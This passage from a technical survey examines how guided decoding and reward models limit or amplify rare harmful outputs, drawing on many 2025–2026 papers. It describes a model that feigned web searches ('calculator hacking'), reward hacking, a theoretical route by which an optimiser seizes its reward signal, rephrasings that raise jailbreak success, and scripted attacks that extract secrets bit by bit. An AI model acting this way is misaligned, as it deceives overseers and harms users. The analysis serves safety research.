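Another approach breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If 10% of prompts produce a fairly bad response, 10% of those produce a worse one, and so on through five levels, the probability of the worst response is 1 in 100,000. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method to estimate how often prompts make models write excessively long answers. It needed as few as 200 evaluations, and it worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it requires only ordinary access to the model.

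Length varies by degree, so the search can follow small changes in it. Xun and colleagues argue that most unwanted behaviours are all-or-nothing; for example, an agent either tries to hack a website or it doesn't. Eshra and colleagues also had to draw prompts from an artificial distribution, and their estimates varied substantially with the distribution they chose. They warn against treating the results as rates in real use.

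The estimators become unreliable at still lower probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, using very small models of one to four layers. Some methods never found an input that triggered the event, so they returned exactly zero, while another tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that overestimates may be preferable in audits of catastrophic risk. They are preferable here because an estimate of zero remains zero when multiplied by K, however large K is.

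### Ordinary traffic and the worst prompt

Developers can measure average risk on ordinary prompts fairly well. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, has an unreleased model write the next response, and counts the misbehaviour to forecast how often it will occur after release. Across about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

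The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the actual rate was 35.2. The limit on guided risk changes in proportion to p, so for best-of-64 it would have been 0.11% on the forecast and 2.3% on the actual rate. The study's threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003%, and best-of-64 could raise a rate at that threshold to 0.19%. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

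None of this limits the risk from a prompt chosen to cause harm. A jailbreak can raise p above 1/K, where the K-fold limit no longer guarantees anything.

A small change in wording can make a harmful answer much more likely. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each harmful request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated 1-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer. When asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", it had an estimated 19% chance. With a reward that favored harmful answers, best-of-64 would give a harmful answer about 0.006% of the time for the first wording and almost always for the second.

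In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to try to predict how likely the worst prompt in a large deployment is to produce a harmful output. They measure this probability, p, for each test prompt, even when it is tiny. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that −ln p for the worst of N prompts should fall as a power of N. They fit this curve to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to the size of the deployment.

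For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has a risk of 1 in a million and the worst in 1,000 has a risk of 1 in 100,000. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 11.5, a factor of 0.83, and should fall by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast risk is about 1 in 3,000 for the worst of 100,000 prompts and about 1 in 800 for the worst of a million. A developer who used best-of-64 on a million prompts should plan for a guided risk of up to 8% on one of them.

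Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across all their settings the figure was 72%, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other wordings.

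The forecasts also assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. That may be reasonable for ordinary users, but an attacker who keeps adjusting a prompt until it works samples from a different distribution. Jones and colleagues say they did not study this case.

### Why a predictive model leaves room for harm

Testing can show that p is small on some set of prompts. The criticism of the base model by Cohen and colleagues, mentioned earlier, concerns situations nobody has tested. In full, it has four premises:

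1. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor leaves some probability on things people would never do.
2. An optimiser can make those things likely.
3. Behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward has a short description.
4. A careful predictor is especially reluctant to rule out behaviour with a short description.

Near-maximum reward could be dangerous, for instance if the surest way to get it is to seize control of the reward signal. A limit on KL divergence from the predictor may not prevent that danger.

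One reason is that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. With ordinary distances, if A is near B and B is near C, A cannot be very far from C. Suppose trusted people never give a certain harmful response, and the base model gives it 1 time in 10,000 but otherwise responds as they do. The divergence of the people from the base model is only 0.0001 nats. A guided decoder identical to the base model has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes gives the harmful response.

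Training a model to predict people keeps the first of these divergences small. It penalises the model heavily for treating things people do as nearly impossible, but only slightly for giving a little probability to things they don't do. Limiting the maximum ratio between probabilities works better in principle, because if guidance multiplies the base model's probabilities by at most K, and those are at most L times people's, then the guided probabilities are at most K × L times people's, but ordinary training puts no limit on L.

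The main theorem concerns an idealised predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives an explanation n bits long a starting weight of 2^-n. For any event that has not yet happened in the system's history, and any level of reward below the best achievable, some way of acting reaches that reward once the event occurs and diverges from the predictor by at most about Δ bits. Δ is the length of a program that describes the event, the reward and the target level, plus a constant for the code that searches for a plan.

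The proof pairs each explanation of how people behave with a twin that makes the same predictions until the event and predicts reward-seeking behaviour afterwards. The twin's program is at most Δ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. No amount of data from before the event can change this ratio, because both explanations predict that data equally well. The predictor therefore gives the reward-seeking behaviour at least 2^(−Δ) of its probability, even if the people it learned from would never behave that way.

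More training data barely helps. It leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, so the simplest one left takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Their experiment with Mixtral tests part of this argument. In it, a teacher rewarded for cheerful student replies learned to say nothing. With a budget of 10 nats, a trained model can always do something that the base model does about 1 time in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even 1 in 22,000 training conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. They infer that the trained teacher was more than 10 nats from real conversations, though it stayed within 10 nats of the base model, which predicts them. GPT-3.5 judged the base model's teaching more complex and unpredictable than the 20-nat teacher's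 in 96% of comparisons, and than the 10-nat teacher's in 71%.

These results fit premises 1, 2 and 4. The researchers acknowledge that the results don't confirm premise 3, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to how much reward it earns. The evidence is also thin, with three training runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because the teacher had learned too little.

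### Which steps carry over to decoding

Premises 1 and 4 concern only the base model, so they apply however the reward is used. The failure of the triangle inequality also applies in every case. The theorem's predictor is an idealisation. The base model here has usually had safety training too, so it no longer only predicts what people would do. But tests by Angell and colleagues show that safety-trained models still assign some probability to answers their training was meant to remove.

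Whether premise 2 holds depends on the decoder. Best-of-64 can only choose among 64 sampled responses. A token-by-token decoder with a well-trained scorer is closer to the optimiser in the argument, since it can steer towards a response the base model would almost never produce.

Premise 3 applies least well to a chatbot whose reward scores one response at a time, because planning beyond that response would do little to increase the reward. It is more relevant when the "response" is a long series of actions by an agent.

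The theorem's relevance also depends on the size of the KL budget. If Δ were 1,000 bits, for illustration, the theorem would require a budget of about 690 nats. Best-of-64 has a budget of 3.17 nats, which is less than 5 bits and too few to describe any such plan. The theorem therefore has little bearing on a decoder that limits each response separately. It is a more serious problem for a system with one large lifetime budget, because the system could use most of that budget at a single moment. Under a K-fold limit, the same 1,000 bits would guarantee only that the base model gives the harmful plan a probability of at least about 10⁻³⁰¹, which is still negligible when multiplied by 64. The danger for a decoder with a K-fold limit is that a real base model gives harmful behaviour far more probability than this minimum.

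### A base model that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the base model instead of the limit. Their version uses a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If these minimums sum to less than 1, the system uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help.

Suppose three equally plausible models give a harmful action probabilities of 0%, 1% and 2%, and give the remaining probability to a safe action. An ordinary predictor averages them and gives the harmful action 1%. The cautious version gives the harmful action 0% and the safe action 98%, and requests help the other 2% of the time.

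If the true description of the trusted person is in the set, the cautious model never gives any action more probability than the person would. Any KL or K-fold limit relative to the model is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person. The proof allows for a small chance that the true description drops out of the set, which the designer can reduce by keeping more models.

The obvious drawback is that the model interrupts its work to ask for help. In theory, these interruptions become rarer, because the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over unlimited time, so the probability must approach zero. Nobody knows how to build the cautious model efficiently. A collection of separately trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the collection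 covers every important possibility.

### Risk over many queries

Even a very small p adds up over many prompts. If a service answers N prompts with base risks p₁ to p_N, its expected number of harmful responses under a K-fold limit is at most K · (p₁ + … + p_N). Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a 1-in-a-million chance of harm, which produce one harmful response a day on average. With K = 64, that average could rise to 64.

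At that volume, best-of-64 would need an average p of about 4 in 100 billion to keep the expected number to one a year. Establishing this would take about 70 billion clean samples, or 192 years of the service's traffic. Jones and colleagues likewise found that the chance of at least one harmful output can be high even when no single prompt is especially dangerous.

That sum covers responses that are harmful on their own. Harm that a user assembles from many responses can grow much faster, as in the earlier example of a model that revealed a secret file one binary digit at a time. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* proves that lowering K slows this kind of copying but does not prevent it.

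Suppose K = 1.1, the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip, and the other model gives the correct binary digit 55% of the time. One answer reveals almost nothing, but a user can ask for the same digit repeatedly and take the majority answer. About 2,300 answers per digit are enough to recover a 1,000-digit file exactly with 99% probability. This takes about 2.3 million queries in total, which is a lot to send by hand but manageable with a script.

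A second result shows that the main method for near access-freeness can reproduce a memorised book in response to a single prompt. The method combines two models by taking the smaller of their probabilities for each response and rescaling. Suppose one model has memorised a book and always outputs it when a prompt describes the book's ideas. The other was not trained on the book but, like any language model, gives its text a tiny probability. The first model gives every other text zero probability, so the book is the only response left, and rescaling makes it certain. The method's guarantee still holds, because its K varies from prompt to prompt and is enormous on this one. Best-of-n avoids this failure because its K is the same on every prompt.

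Cohen also reviews an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on image generators protected by a related filter. The attacker requests an image many times and keeps the one most like the copyrighted picture. Compared with requesting a single image, this raised the copying rate from 0.40% to 13.64% when the prompt was the picture's original caption, and from 8.52% to 77.36% when the prompt was optimised for the attack. The published filter kept drafts whose ratio was below a fixed limit, while the filter tested here kept a fixed share of drafts, those with the lowest ratios. Cohen still considers the results strong evidence of a weakness in the published filter.

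## What can be guaranteed when the reward is nearly right

Most of the limits described so far hold even if an adversary chooses the reward. Developers who train a reward model in good faith also know something about its accuracy. A small average error limits how much quality a decoder can lose by using the reward model, but it limits rare harm much less, because the average hardly depends on how the reward model scores responses that the base model almost never gives.

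### Error and coverage

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* sets out a framework that later papers build on or argue with. Each response has a true reward t(y), its real quality, and a learned reward r(y), which is all the decoder can see. On a given prompt, the reward model's error ε is its root-mean-square error over the base model's own responses:

ε² = Σ b(y) · (r(y) − t(y))².

Users see responses from the guided distribution g, where the error may be larger. Writing w for the ratio g/b, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

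Suppose the reward r differs from the true reward t by a root-mean-square error of at most ε on responses sampled from the base model b. If guided decoding samples from g(y) = b(y) · w(y), the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the average absolute error on its responses: Σ g(y) · |r(y) − t(y)| = Σ b(y) · w(y) · |r(y) − t(y)| ≤ √C · ε, with C = Σ b(y) · w(y)².

The coverage coefficient C equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence from the base model. It is 1 for the base model itself and about 32 for best-of-64. A root-mean-square error of 0.01 on ordinary responses could therefore become an average error of up to 0.057 on the responses that best-of-64 returns.

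The paper measures a decoder by its regret, which is how far its average true reward falls below that of some better distribution, called the comparator. A simplified example shows why some regret is unavoidable. Suppose a set S of responses has base probability 1/C, and the reward model scores every response 0.5. The true reward is also 0.5 outside S. Inside S, it is either 0.5 + δ or 0.5 − δ, with δ = √C · ε, so the reward model's error is ε in both cases.

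A decoder that has access only to the base model and the learned reward must behave the same way in both cases. If it answers from S with probability s, its regret is δ(1 − s) in the first case against a comparator that always answers from S, and δs in the second against one that never does. At least one of these regrets is δ/2 or more, however many samples the decoder draws. The paper proves a similar result for every base model. For any comparator coverage C of at least 16 that the base model allows, no decoder can guarantee a regret below √C · ε/4. With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.025.

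### What the framework implies for safety

To apply this to safety, let the true reward be 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. The average true reward under guidance is then 1 − q, where q is the guided risk, and regret is q minus the comparator's risk. If the comparator is the base model, regret is q − p, the risk guidance adds.

Coverage is rarely the obstacle here. A comparator that keeps only the base model's safe responses has a coverage of 1/(1 − p), which reaches 16 only if the base model is unsafe about 94% of the time. The obstacle is the error. From the inequality above,

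q ≤ 1 − (average learned reward under guidance) + √C · ε.

Suppose the base risk is 1 in 10,000 and a faulty reward model gives every safe response 0.99 and every harmful response 1. It ranks every harmful response above every safe one, yet its mean squared error is only 0.0002, so ε is about 0.014. Best-of-64 with this reward returns a harmful response 0.64% of the time, the highest rate any reward could cause with 64 draws. The formula based on the reward model's accuracy gives a limit of about 9%, so the limit based on the number of draws is about 14 times as strict in this case.

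Accuracy gives the stricter limit only if the mean squared error is below about 1.3 in a million. A reward model that gave full marks to 1.3% of the base model's harmful responses, and was otherwise perfect, would be at that threshold.

Errors measured on ordinary base-model responses are therefore a poor guide to errors on rare unsafe ones. A developer who checked the faulty reward model on 1,000 responses would have a 90% chance of seeing no harmful response, and would measure an error of 0.01. Comparing pairs of responses has the same problem. Only about 1 pair in 5,000 would contain a harmful response, so a reward model could rank 99.98% of pairs correctly and still put every harmful response at the top.

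### Why best-of-n eventually gets worse

Best-of-n can return a response at most n times as often as the base model does, so its mean squared error is at most n · ε². For rewards between 0 and R, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves that, once n is large enough relative to the coverage, the regret is at most about

R · C · ln(R/ε)/n + √n · ε,

up to a constant factor. More draws shrink the first term, because the pool is more likely to contain a good response, but they enlarge the second, which is the cost of reward hacking. With R and C at 1, ε at 0.01, and constants and logarithms ignored, the sum is 0.13 at n = 10, 0.09 at n = 34 and 0.32 at n = 1,000.

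Even at the best n, the guarantee for best-of-n shrinks only as ε^(2/3), while the lower bound for all decoders shrinks as ε. The paper constructs cases in which best-of-n does this badly. These cases rely on responses with a small base probability that enter the pool only when n is large.

Best-of-n does better when the comparator's largest probability ratio is small as well as its average ratio. This is the case for yes-or-no rewards such as correctness, where the best distribution is the base model restricted to correct answers and every ratio is the same. Best-of-n is then close to optimal if n is well chosen. Safety is also a yes-or-no property, but close to optimal here means a regret of about ε. An ε of 0.014 is 140 times a base risk of 1 in 10,000.

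### InferenceTimePessimism

The paper's own decoder, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the amount of sampling from the strength of guidance. It aims for the distribution that maximises learned reward minus a chi-squared penalty of strength β, and the solution has linear weights instead of exponential ones:

g(y) = b(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β).

The number λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The decoder works in three steps:

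1. It draws N responses, scores them and finds the λ that makes their average weight equal to 1.
2. It draws a second batch and accepts each response with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. It returns the first accepted response, or one further draw from the base model if it accepts none.

Setting β to about ε/√C gives regret of order √C · ε, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. The guarantee holds for every sufficiently large N, so extra computation cannot push performance below the guaranteed level. The decoder needs roughly R/β draws, whereas exact sampling under a KL penalty can need exp(R/β).

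Taken on its own, the regret guarantee is weak for rare harm, since it allows an added risk of order ε. The weights imply something stronger. Because λ is at least the average learned reward minus β, no response can become more than

1 + (highest reward − average reward)/β

times as likely. In the example of the faulty reward model, the harmful responses score only 0.01 above the average. At β = 0.014 they become 1.7 times as likely, compared with 64 times under best-of-64, which ignores the size of the gap. If the reward also measured helpfulness and averaged 0.6, the same β would allow a factor of about 29. These figures describe the ideal distribution, and the decoder has to estimate λ from samples.

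The experiments used questions with checkable answers. The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over the base model, Phi-3-Mini, first for InferenceTimePessimism and then for best-of-8,192.

| Reward model | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU (maths and chemistry) | MATH (harder maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B parameters | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
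| Llama-RM, 3B | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| ARMO-RM, 7B | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

InferenceTimePessimism did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured it, because the researchers chose the best β but kept n at 8,192. The clearest benefit came with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-n did worse than the base model. Wachi and colleagues apply the same penalty after a safety filter.

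### A dispute about how to measure error

Sriraman and Block object to the framework's use of squared error. Multiplying every score by 10 changes the squared error but not the response that best-of-n picks. In addition, most reward models learn from comparisons, so the numerical true reward may not correspond to anything real. Sriraman and Block instead measure error by how often the learned and true rewards disagree about which of two base-model responses is better, and performance by win rate.

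On these measures, best-of-n is optimal when n is well chosen, but it still leads to reward hacking when n is too large. The chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse than the paper's own alternative, which adds up the amounts by which responses' probabilities exceed M times their base probabilities and penalises the total. If that total is E, the guided risk is at most M · p + E, so a penalty strong enough to keep E at zero gives a K-fold limit with K = M.

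*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) extends the analysis to preferences that no single score can represent, such as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Its guarantee is again a product of error and coverage.

The result about win rate helps explain why best-of-n works well in practice, but win rate is a poor measure of safety. If a decoder replaced 1% of its answers with dangerous ones, its win rate would fall by at most one percentage point.

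### When true quality rises and then falls

Khalaf and colleagues define the hacking threshold as the strength of guidance beyond which reward hacking lowers true reward. In best-of-n, more draws always help if true quality keeps rising with the learned score's percentile, but if quality falls near the top, enough draws will lead to picking responses from that range.

They state that, for any bounded true reward, the average either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once as the number of draws increases. This is true if quality has a single peak as the percentile rises, but can fail otherwise. Suppose responses are good only between the 50th and 90th percentiles and above the 99th. The chance of returning a good response is 41% with one draw, 63% with three, 29% with 25 and 63% with 100.

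Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the turning point. It needs a set of responses with both learned and true scores, where the true scores might come from a stronger but slower judge. It converts the learned scores to percentiles u and solves for the strength at which a small increase stops helping. For best-of-n the condition is

∫₀¹ t(u) · (1 + n · ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

For soft best-of-n with a fixed pool size, the algorithm adjusts β until the true reward and the learned percentile are uncorrelated among the responses it selects.

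In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relationship between learned and true reward for the highest-scoring ones. When they reversed only the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n with about 50 or more draws. In a second test, they trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Tuning again found the peak in true reward where there was one. The best setting was no guidance where following the learned reward always lowered the true one.

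HedgeTune maximises average quality, which can make rare harmful responses much more common. Suppose a response's quality equals its reward percentile, on a scale from 0 to 1, except that the top 1 in 10,000 responses are harmful and have a quality of 0. Average quality is then highest at an n of about 100, where 1% of responses are harmful, 100 times the base rate. If harmful responses score −100, the best n falls to about 9 and the harmful share to 0.09%, so the result depends heavily on the score the developer gives harm.

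The calibration data must also contain harmful responses. The second test used 12,600 responses per prompt. At a base risk of 1 in 10,000, a set of that size has a 28% chance of containing no harmful response. In that case, quality would appear to keep rising with n.

### Heavy-tailed error

A different failure occurs when the learned reward is enormously wrong on a few responses. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the learned reward as true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, a policy can achieve arbitrarily high learned reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model and no gain in utility.

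The proof takes the responses that score above some threshold T and raises their total probability to c/T. This adds at least about c to the average reward, since each of them scores more than T. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

(c/T) · ln( (c/T) / P(score > T) ).

Suppose the probability of a score above T is 1/T³. With c = 10 and T at one million, the average learned reward rises by about 10 for a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. With T at one billion, the KL divergence falls below one millionth of a nat. If the probability is instead e^(−T), the same gain requires about 10 nats, however large T is.

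In the first case, 99,999 of every 100,000 responses still come from ordinary base-model behaviour, so utility barely changes. The remaining one comes from a group of responses that guidance has made ten trillion times as likely, and the KL penalty does not prevent that group from being harmful.

The change does show up in the chi-squared divergence, which is about 100 million here. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the average reward can rise by at most √χ² times the reward's standard deviation under the base model. This bound requires only that the standard deviation be finite. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves similar guarantees for Rényi divergences. It also shows that the reward from best-of-n grows at most in proportion to (ln n)^(1/θ), where θ is 2 for bell-shaped tails and below 1 for heavy ones. Going from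 64 draws to 10,000 multiplies this limit by about 1.5 when θ is 2 and by about 4.9 when θ is 1/2.

Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty makes utility grow without limit if utility and error are independent and light-tailed and utility has no upper bound. They think independence probably fails in practice, and they give an example of why this matters. In it, utility is normally distributed and only responses of middling utility have errors, which average zero and have light tails. Nearly all responses with very high scores are then middling ones with large positive errors, so selecting them yields no gain in utility.

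They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens didn't clearly show whether the tail was heavy. An automated search for high-scoring text found little to exploit. Using the search's best result 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

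These results suggest that the reward models were light-tailed, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Light-tailed scores also don't prove that the errors are light-tailed or independent of quality. Bounding the reward rules out this particular failure but not rare harm, since the faulty reward model in the earlier example never gave a score above 1.

### Less caution where the reward seems reliable

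InferenceTimePessimism can give up good answers when the reward is accurate. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, propose adjusting the caution for each prompt. Their decoder draws N responses, scales the scores to lie between 0 and 1, and uses about √N of the highest to estimate a tail index κ. It then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a fixed reference value, and weights each response by

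(1 + (α − 1) · r/β)^(1/(α − 1)).

As α approaches 1, the weights become exponential, as in soft best-of-n. At α = 2 they are linear, as in InferenceTimePessimism. "Heavy-tailed" has a different meaning here, namely that many responses score close to the maximum. The decoder follows the reward more cautiously in that case and more aggressively when high scores are rare.

The risk multiplier depends heavily on α. At β = 0.1, a response that scores 1 has 22,026 times the weight of one that scores 0 when α is near 1, 36 times when α = 1.5 and 11 times when α = 2. The number of draws separately caps the multiplier.

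Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on GSM8K, MMLU, MATH and a set of general instructions, with up to 1,024 draws. Best-of-n and soft best-of-n typically improved and then declined, while InferenceTimePessimism levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached higher peaks than InferenceTimePessimism without the later decline. The researchers warn that the tail estimate is noisy below about 50 draws and can be misleading when scores form several clusters. A small group of harmful responses with unusually high scores would form such a cluster. The estimate also uses only the learned scores, so it is the same for an accurate reward and an adversarial one that produces the same scores.

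*From Curiosity to Caution* lowers the scores of individual responses that look unfamiliar. A small network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical base-model responses. Its error is usually higher on text unlike those responses, so the decoder subtracts a multiple of the error from the reward and picks the response with the highest adjusted score.

The predictor was trained only on GSM8K prompts. The table gives each selection rule's peak accuracy, then its accuracy at 512 draws.

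| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Familiarity only | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |

On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model worked better than using it. In one GSM8K example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the familiarity penalty moved it to 996th. A more powerful predictor reproduced the features more accurately but led to worse answers, because it was also accurate on unusual text and so no longer flagged that text.

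The researchers expect the method to carry over to safety, but they tested it only on reasoning tasks. A wrong answer that exploits a reward model often looks odd, as the long answer did. Harmful instructions can be fluent, well organised and similar in form to thousands of harmless answers, so a low prediction error would not show that they are safe. The penalty could also count against an appropriate refusal if the predictor's training data contained few refusals.

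## Adding a separate safety model to the decoder

Developers can train a second model to recognise harm and use it to restrict which responses the decoder can choose, instead of penalising unfamiliar text. A perfect safety model would block harmful responses even on prompts where the base model usually gives one, which a limit of K times the base risk can't do. Real safety models make mistakes, so the protection depends on what the second model measures and how the decoder uses it.

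### Subtracting the cost of harm from the reward

Chittepu and colleagues train a cost model, h(y), on judgements of which of two answers is more harmful. Their method, Lagrangian Reward Augmentation or LARA, seeks the highest average reward, minus the usual KL penalty of strength β, while keeping the average cost at or below a chosen limit τ. It replaces the reward with

r(y) − λ · h(y),

where λ is a price for each unit of harm. For a fixed λ, the best distribution is exponential reweighting with this combined score. The right price minimises

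G(λ) = β · E[ln Z(λ)] + λτ,

where Z(λ) is the base model's average of exp((r − λh)/β) on a prompt, and E averages over prompts. The slope of G is τ minus the average cost of the reweighted distribution. The second derivative of G is the average variance of the cost divided by β, which is never negative, so the average cost can only fall as λ rises. A binary search can therefore find the λ at which the average cost equals τ. If the reward alone already meets the limit, λ is zero.

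The proof assumes that rewards and costs are bounded and that some distribution has an average cost strictly below τ. To estimate λ, Chittepu and colleagues drew 20 base-model responses to each of 2,000 prompts. They then used the combined score for best-of-20 sampling with a version of Llama-3.2-3B.

| Limit on average cost, τ | Price, λ | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
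| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None found | – |

The measured safety cost stayed within every limit for which the method found a penalty weight. Tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.50 made that weight about ten times as large, and the method could not meet a limit of −5.00.

These costs are hard to translate into risks. Like reward scores, they have no natural zero, and the main experiments used a limit of −4 for Llama and 0.8 for another model, Qwen. As Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge, a limit on the average cost can also still allow some harmful answers. If safe answers have a cost of −5 and harmful ones have a cost of 10, an average of −4 allows 6.7% of answers to be harmful.

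Scoring harmful answers 1 and all others 0 would make τ a ceiling on the average guided risk. But at the running example's base risk of 1 in 10,000, the 40,000 calibration responses would contain only about four harmful ones.

The limit holds exactly only for the ideal reweighted distribution over whole responses. Suppose the base model gives a safe and a harmful answer equally often, and the harmful one has a combined score 0.01 higher. At β = 1, the ideal distribution gives the harmful answer 50.2% of the time, while best-of-20 gives it almost every time. The evidence that best-of-20 meets the limit therefore comes from the measurements in the table. Token-level methods are even further from the ideal distribution.

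Chittepu and colleagues also prove that the estimate of λ becomes accurate with enough prompts and enough responses per prompt, but the constants in their error bound are very large. If β is 1 and the reward, the cost and λ are all at most 1 in absolute value, the bound for 20 responses per prompt allows an error of about 345 in the average cost, which must lie between −1 and 1.

A harm penalty weight λ calibrated for one reward may be wrong for another. Suppose someone uses h(y) as the reward, so that the most harmful answers score highest. With λ = 0.6, the combined score is 0.4 · h(y), which still favours harmful answers. Safer answers would score higher only if λ exceeded 1. A service that accepts arbitrary rewards would need to clip each one and recalibrate λ.

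Chittepu and colleagues used separate reward and cost models to judge answers to 1,024 test prompts. Among the decoding methods, best-of-20 with the calibrated penalty balanced helpfulness and safety best, but Safe RLHF, which retrains the language model, did better. The token-level methods were all less helpful than the unguided model.

When GPT-4o-mini judged the same answers, changing λ barely affected the best-of-20 scores. GPT's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models, and the researchers conclude that GPT rates the two as a single quality. Alternatively, the improvement may be partly specific to learned cost models of this kind.

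### A safety budget for each response

A separate budget for each response prevents safe answers from offsetting unsafe ones. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of best-of-500 on Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training. The first subtracted five times the safety cost from the reward. Its average cost was −1.27, but only 52% of its answers stayed within a fixed cost budget. The second heavily penalised any answer that exceeded the budget and scored the rest by reward alone. Its average cost was higher, at 0.42, yet 66% of its answers stayed within the budget.

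Their own method, InferenceGuard, keeps track of the budget as the response grows. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the work in 2026 as *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. The decoder's state normally consists of the prompt and the tokens written so far. InferenceGuard adds the remaining budget, z, which starts at a chosen value d. Leaving aside a discount factor close to 1, the update after each token is

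new z = old z − safety cost of the token.

The method gives an infinite penalty to any response that uses up its budget. A decoder with any chance of producing such a response has an infinite average penalty, so a decoder with a finite average penalty never exceeds the budget. The best such decoder gets the highest reward possible within the budget.

"Almost surely" in the paper's title means that the probability of staying within the budget is 1. A language model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit can write only finitely many responses, so here this means the ideal decoder can never return an over-budget response. The result applies to each response separately, unlike LARA's limit, which applies to the average.

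The theorem assumes that a decoder with a finite penalty exists. For a single prompt, this requires only one response within the budget, such as a plain refusal with a low cost. The theorem also assumes that no token has a negative cost, because a harmless passage could otherwise restore budget that a harmful one had used. The average costs in the experiments were often negative, so a decoder using this cost model would have to set negative values to zero to meet the assumption.

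"Safe" in this theorem means only that the cost model's total stays within the budget d. If d is 10, a harmful answer with a cost of 8 passes, as does any harm the cost model fails to detect. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the decoder stays near the base model. The optimal decoder returns the highest-reward response within the budget, even if the base model would almost never write it.

Finding that response exactly is impractical, so InferenceGuard searches in blocks of 32 tokens. It samples many candidate continuations, keeps the best quarter and repeats. In one version, the cost model scores the unfinished responses directly. Another version adds a critic, a network with about 0.7 billion parameters that takes the language model's internal state as input. The critic predicts the final reward and whether any budget will remain. The search treats a candidate as safe if the critic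 gives it more than a 50% chance of finishing within the budget.

If every candidate fails, the decoder draws a second batch, banning at each position the tokens that the failed candidates had there. It then continues even if none of the new candidates passes, so the theorem doesn't cover the decoder as implemented. The ban also changes the distribution of candidates, so the limits for choosing among ordinary base-model samples no longer apply.

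Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on Alpaca and on Beaver-7B-v3, a safety-trained model, with a budget of 10.

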